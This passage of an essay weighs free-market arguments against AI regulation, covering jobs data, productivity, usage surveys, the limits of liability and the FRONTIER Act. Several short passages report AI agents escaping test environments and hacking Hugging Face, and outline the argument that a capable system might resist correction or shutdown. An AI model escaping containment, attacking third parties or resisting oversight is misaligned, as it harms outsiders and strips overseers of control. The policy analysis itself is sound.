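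- **France.** Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, but firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other firms.
- **Evidence against an effect.** *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of workers aged 20 to 29 that found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment after accounting for remote work and the economic downturn. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites another that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a large American household survey.

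AI probably explains some of the gap for young workers, since the gap appears in several countries' records and mostly in hiring. How much of the gap AI explains is unknown.

Basharzad doesn't mention the payroll study, although its first version came out a year before his article. He criticises a survey in which four in ten employers thought entry-level roles could disappear within five years, and he is right that this is only a forecast. He counters it with the economist Valentin Boboc's claim that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at firms that adopt AI aggressively.

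Good evidence supports something like Boboc's claim. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) covers more than 21,000 American firms, using spending data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Firms in the top third for early AI spending per employee increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after adoption. Firms that spent less on AI had no significant change in total headcount.

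But the adopters were already larger and faster-growing than other firms, and more likely to have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably buy AI tools and hire graduates in the same year, even if the tools don't cause the hiring. And if AI does help these firms grow, they may be taking customers from competitors, who then hire fewer people. Entry-level jobs can therefore grow at heavy adopters while shrinking across an occupation. So Basharzad is wrong that we would expect these jobs to decline at heavy adopters if AI were eliminating entry-level positions.

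### Is British policy to blame for youth unemployment?

Basharzad's other example is the United Kingdom, where more than a million people aged 16 to 24 are not in education, employment or training (NEET). He blames higher employer National Insurance contributions (a tax on wages), more generous sickness benefits and large minimum wage increases.

He is right that the problem is serious. The Learning and Work Institute puts the NEET rate at 13.5%, the highest since 2013. Clegg (2026), in *We can’t overlook education and benefits*, cites Eurostat data in which no other European member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a higher rate. Making young workers more expensive to employ could well have contributed.

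However, Basharzad takes his £125 billion estimate of the annual cost from a government-commissioned review with a different diagnosis. The review's interim report, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Young people and work* (2026), shows that the NEET rate has barely been below 10% in 25 years, so recent policy, such as the National Insurance increase that took effect in April 2025, can't be the whole explanation. According to Policy Connect's summary, the review's main argument is that the institutions meant to get young people into work were not designed to work together. Nearly 60% of young people who are NEET aren't looking for a job, so "youth unemployment" is a misleading name for much of the problem.

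None of this shows that AI is the cause either. The NEET rate was high long before ChatGPT. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because if a trainee costs more to employ, a firm has more reason to try AI instead.

### Has AI raised productivity?

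AI seems to have raised productivity a little. Brookings (2026) describes research in which higher AI use in the United States than in Europe is associated with a small American productivity advantage across industries and no difference in employment. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, republished a European Central Bank article that cites early evidence of larger productivity gains at EU firms that adopt AI, without short-term job losses. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that about half of adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

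Small early effects are normal for a new technology. Cochrane's remark echoes one that the economist Robert Solow made about computers in the 1980s, which Brynjolfsson recalls in an interview with Krugman, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*. American productivity growth later sped up, in the second half of the 1990s. This weakens Basharzad's inference from today's statistics, but it also supports Hazlitt's followers, because the computer boom came with plenty of jobs.

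### Does wide use show that AI is good for people?

Dawson's argument is mostly about what people can buy with their wages. She starts from Milton and Rose Friedman's observation that modern plumbing would have done little for the rich of ancient Greece, who had servants to carry their water. She argues that AI likewise does little for the wealthy, who already have chefs, gardeners and researchers, while she uses ChatGPT to plan meals and a garden and to make sense of Jacques Derrida.

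This is a good point, and *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), supports it. A fifth of American adults say they use chatbots for medical advice, which the rich can get by ringing a doctor. But the rich also benefit from AI as owners of the companies that make and use it. Dawson's argument covers the free tutor somebody could gain from AI, but not the pay rise the same person could lose to it.

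Some of her usage figures come from the same survey, which covered 5,119 adults in February 2026. She first writes that 38% of adults use chatbots for tasks in the workplace, then asks in the next sentence why 38% of employees do. The second version is right, because Pew's figure is for employed adults. Only about six in ten American adults have a job, so workplace users are nearer 23% of all adults. She is also right that about half of adults use chatbots, as Pew's figure is 49%.

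Dawson then asks why so many people would use AI if they didn't think it benefited them. Economists call this inference revealed preference, meaning that people presumably value what they choose to use or buy. Pew's results mostly support her. Thirty per cent of adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users report a gain.

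But a choice shows only what the person making it expects to gain. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write better emails also benefits, and his victims have no say in it. The same objection applies to her question about why people would use AI at work if it threatened their jobs. AI may save an experienced accountant an hour a day, and her firm may then decide not to hire a trainee. The accountant is right to use AI, but the usage figures don't include the trainee who wasn't hired.

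People may also use AI because others do. Suppose a hundred students apply for ten places on a course, and admission depends on an essay. If only one student uses a chatbot, she improves her chances. If all hundred do, there are still only ten places, and anyone who stops falls behind. Every student could use AI while wishing that nobody did. It is therefore not inconsistent for students to use AI and also boo commencement speakers who praise it, though Dawson seems to find this odd.

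The same pressure exists at work. According to a figure cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 35% of entry-level job postings require AI skills, and the Brookings research found that American managers encourage staff to use AI. The choices of some of the 38% therefore reflect their employer's preference as well as their own.

Many Americans use AI and worry about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect it to do good. Adults under 30 use it more than older people and are more pessimistic. The pessimists could be wrong, as many people were about earlier machines. Pressure to adopt a technology also doesn't make it harmful. Most people had little choice about email, and few would want to go back to the post. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes ordinary people as drafted into the AI race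 without their consent. That description doesn't really fit someone who asks ChatGPT about her garden, but it is fairer for a graduate who must learn to use AI to get a job that it may later take over.

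## Are existing laws enough, as FEE's writers argue, even for catastrophic risks?

Existing law covers most of the everyday harm that people and companies do with AI, so Chisholm is right that legislators should look to it first. It protects much less against catastrophes, because courts mostly act after the harm and no company can pay more than it owns. Chisholm leaves room for a preventive rule, one that applies before any harm occurs, and one bill before Congress comes close to meeting his conditions.

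### Chisholm's case for going slowly

Chisholm's article for FEE gives five considerations, starting with the history of panics. Printing, photography, cars and aeroplanes all caused alarm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has charted the usual progression from unconcern to panic to hysteria, after which the fear fades. Chisholm thinks fear of AI is still rising.

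In his own summary, though, the fear fades partly because "risks are addressed". Cars became less frightening after governments brought in driving tests and speed limits. A list of technologies that turned out well also leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where people who worried were right. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument to sceptics on the left, that wolves do exist even though the boy who cried wolf was wrong about the timing.

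Chisholm's next two points are better. People notice a deepfake more than a tumour that an algorithm caught early, and regulators have the same bias for career reasons. Officials who approve a drug that kills someone face hearings, but nobody can name the person who died because a drug was delayed. But it isn't obvious whether this bias would make regulators too strict or too lax about a catastrophe that has never happened, since it has no identifiable victims either.

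He also borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, concentrated interests usually beat large, dispersed ones. Chisholm treats safety agencies and advocacy groups as the concentrated interests and the future beneficiaries of innovation as the dispersed ones. But the leading AI developers are few and rich, while almost everyone would suffer in a catastrophe. Olson's theory therefore gives at least as much reason to expect too little AI regulation as too much.

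### Drones, seat belts and reactors

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require operators to keep their drones in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. The FAA proposed a rule to ease this in August 2025, but it had not taken effect when Chisholm wrote 14 months later. He complains that Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek approval and start-ups often can't. His complaint seems fair, but the proposed remedy is itself a general rule that officials write in advance, and it would replace many case-by-case decisions.

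Chisholm wonders how long commercial aviation would have taken to develop if today's regulators had been around when the Wright brothers first flew. American aviation went without federal safety regulation until 1926, 23 years after that flight. By then much of the industry wanted regulation, because crashes were scaring off customers.

As an example of an unintended consequence, Chisholm cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of mandatory car safety equipment, writing that more aggressive driving offset "much of the gain". Peltzman actually claimed that the offset was virtually complete, with some car occupants' lives saved while more pedestrians died. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), using data on seat-belt use across the American states, found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people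 drive more dangerously.

Nuclear power is a better example. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills several hundred times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, so a rule that delays a reactor can easily lead to more deaths. But some of nuclear power's good safety record is presumably due to its rules.

### What can existing law do?

Chisholm's fifth point, which he considers the most important, is that generally applicable law has no exemption for AI. Such law applies whatever technology is used. Wire-fraud law covers voice cloning, fair-lending law covers algorithms that decide on loans, and antitrust law covers price-fixing by software.

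His main example is a ruling against Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Moffatt got C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

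So the tribunal didn't need an AI statute. But this was an easy case, with one customer, a written record and a solvent airline. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

Chisholm thinks thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a central rule-maker imagining them. This is the knowledge problem applied to law. Both sides in a lawsuit have a reason to find the facts, and the judge has to settle only that dispute. Other judges can then follow a good decision and depart from a bad one, whereas a mistake in a national statute affects everyone until legislators fix it. He made a similar argument about the end of Chevron deference, the doctrine under which American courts accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

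This describes well how courts learn about common injuries, but it works less well for near misses, because people rarely sue over harm that didn't happen. Jacobin describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after which Anthropic and Meta admitted to escapes of their own. A reporting requirement would inform officials of such events even if nobody sued.

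Legislatures can also learn from one another. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) want states to try different rules and compare the results. This should also appeal to anyone who favours decentralised learning by judges.

Existing law also leaves gaps in who can sue whom. A victim who sues for negligence normally has to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, which may be hard if an AI agent did something nobody told it to do. Chisholm mentions that terms of service assign responsibility, but they don't bind outsiders and often limit what the company owes. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Europe has a similar debate, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,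 2026) connects to the EU's withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Legislators could close these gaps with better liability law, which would fit Chisholm's position.

### What if the damage is more than a company owns?

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion. If its developer is worth $10 billion, a court could take at most $10 billion, so the developer's expected liability is at most $100 million. The other 99.9% of the expected loss falls on other people.

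| Developer's worth | Maximum expected liability | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 10% |

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk, which is worth $50 billion to society. It would save the $10 billion developer only $50 million in expected liability, so fear of lawsuits wouldn't give that company enough reason to buy it. A developer worth $1 trillion would save $5 billion and should buy it. Liability is therefore more useful against giant companies than the standard objection suggests, but even the $1 trillion developer would refuse if the measure cost $10 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to impose liability.

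The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, which is Chisholm's point. He argued that safety regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions seem to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, so there are arguments for both liability and regulation.

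Defenders of liability have several replies:

- **Insurance.** The law could make developers insure themselves, and insurers would then charge careless ones more. But reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have well under $1 trillion in capital worldwide, so nobody could sell $10 trillion of cover. Nuclear power had this problem in 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. American reactor operators now insure themselves and share further costs up to about $16 billion, beyond which the act caps their liability. The government still licenses every reactor. Compulsory insurance is also a preventive rule.
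- **Punitive damages.** The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should punish smaller accidents heavily when they reveal a risk of something much worse. If the $10 billion developer has a 50% chance of causing such an accident first, its expected liability could rise to $5 billion. That is 50 times better than before and still only a twentieth of the expected loss. It would also require a change in the law, since the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.
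- **Injunctions.** Courts can sometimes stop a danger before it causes harm. Somebody has to bring them convincing evidence that the harm is imminent, though, and most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company.
- **Self-preservation.** Developers would die in an extinction too, which is a better incentive than any lawsuit. But a company may still go ahead if it underestimates the danger, or if it expects a rival to build the same system anyway.

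### Basharzad's burden of proof

Writing for FEE, Basharzad accepts that a genuine market failure can justify intervention, and asks "where, exactly, is the market failure in AI today". He also demands clear evidence of widespread economic harm, which is a different test. A company that stores fireworks under a block of flats creates a market failure before anything catches fire, because its neighbours bear most of the risk. The same is true of the $10 billion developer, whose risk also falls mostly on others.

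Basharzad was mainly writing about jobs, where waiting is more reasonable. Employment figures come out every month, job losses usually build up gradually, and governments can compensate people afterwards. None of this is true of a catastrophe that arrives suddenly and can't be reversed.

He also thinks the broad agreement behind the "We Must Act Now" letter should make economists more sceptical, and quotes Hayek quoting Alfred Marshall on the dangers of popular approval. By that standard, economists should also doubt free trade, which they agree on more than almost anything else.

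### Do FEE's writers answer the extinction argument?

Dawson begins her article with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Coxon said that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Jacobin reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is a personal guess, too uncertain to rely on heavily. But even if it is ten times too high, the risk is about 1%, and the loss would be far larger than $10 trillion.

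These warnings rest on the argument that developers train AI systems instead of programming their goals line by line, so a system may end up with aims that nobody chose. If it is also much more capable than people, it may be able to stop them from correcting it or switching it off. Most aims are easier to achieve without human interference, so such a system could kill people without hating them.

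Dawson doesn't dispute any of these steps. After quoting Coxon, she turns to the motives of Altman and Musk, who share some of his concerns, and then to what chatbots do for ordinary people, such as making meal plans. Coxon could agree with her about those benefits and still make his argument. She does ask how anyone could regulate something that is always changing and that most politicians probably don't understand. That is a fair question about regulators, but it isn't a reason to think the technology is safe.

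Chisholm mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, only as an example of panic. He could have argued that a dangerous system would probably cause smaller accidents first, which would give the law time to adapt. The escapes from test environments lend this some support, but such accidents are useful as warnings only if someone has the power to act on them.

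### Would regulation protect the big companies?

Chisholm, Basharzad and Dawson all make some version of the capture argument: large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business, so a safety rule may protect them from competition. This is a good objection to a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year, but a weaker one to a rule that exempts small developers.

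The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is of the second kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with money measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys and report serious safety incidents |
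| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed independent verifier |

A company that spends $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an auditor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one sponsor said the bill covers only a "handful of companies".

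If anything, the thresholds may be too lenient toward newcomers. A developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would escape the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if a dangerous model later takes less computing power to train. Exempting small developers reduces the risk of capture, but liability deters them least, so the exemption leaves out some of the companies for which preventive rules matter most.

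Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. This fits rather well with Olson, but badly with the idea that big developers want heavy rules to crush their rivals.

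In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026) suspects that the leading AI companies want government regulation to keep out newcomers. He proposes a supervised industry body instead, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. But its members would include the same companies, so it would need at least as much protection from capture as a government regulator would. Gruver himself wants legal safeguards against cartels.

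### Does the FRONTIER Act pass Chisholm's test?

Chisholm says a preventive rule needs a named danger, a gap in current law and a remedy that fits. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills by December 2026. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which keeps the independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The act's July text is detailed enough to check against Chisholm's conditions.

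It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

The sponsors did less to show a gap in the law. None of the July bill's nine sections explains what current law lacks, and the summary mentions related frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The federal government has also used export controls to block models. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the Trump administration used them in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access.

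Still, liability can't deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for. A preventive rule can, because the penalty is for breaking the rule. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, but it can pay the bill's fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier. The bill also requires reports of serious incidents, and courts would rarely hear about the ones that involve no harm. These make up three of the four kinds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

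Hayek would have disliked officials using export controls to decide, in near-total secrecy, which models the public may use. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to state the reasons for suspending a model and the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

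The bill's remedy mostly fits the danger. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and lets licensed verifiers judge whether each developer's precautions are adequate. The weakest part is the test they would apply, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the knowledge problem is most serious there. The test could also be too lax. A model with $150 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster would pass, since the expected loss is $100 billion.

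So the FRONTIER Act clearly meets Chisholm's first condition and largely meets his third. It meets his second if the gap itself counts, though he could reasonably tell the sponsors to write it down.

Many supporters of preventive rules want something stronger. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a private market for it doesn't yet exist. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. One of its sponsors says, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).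 Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.
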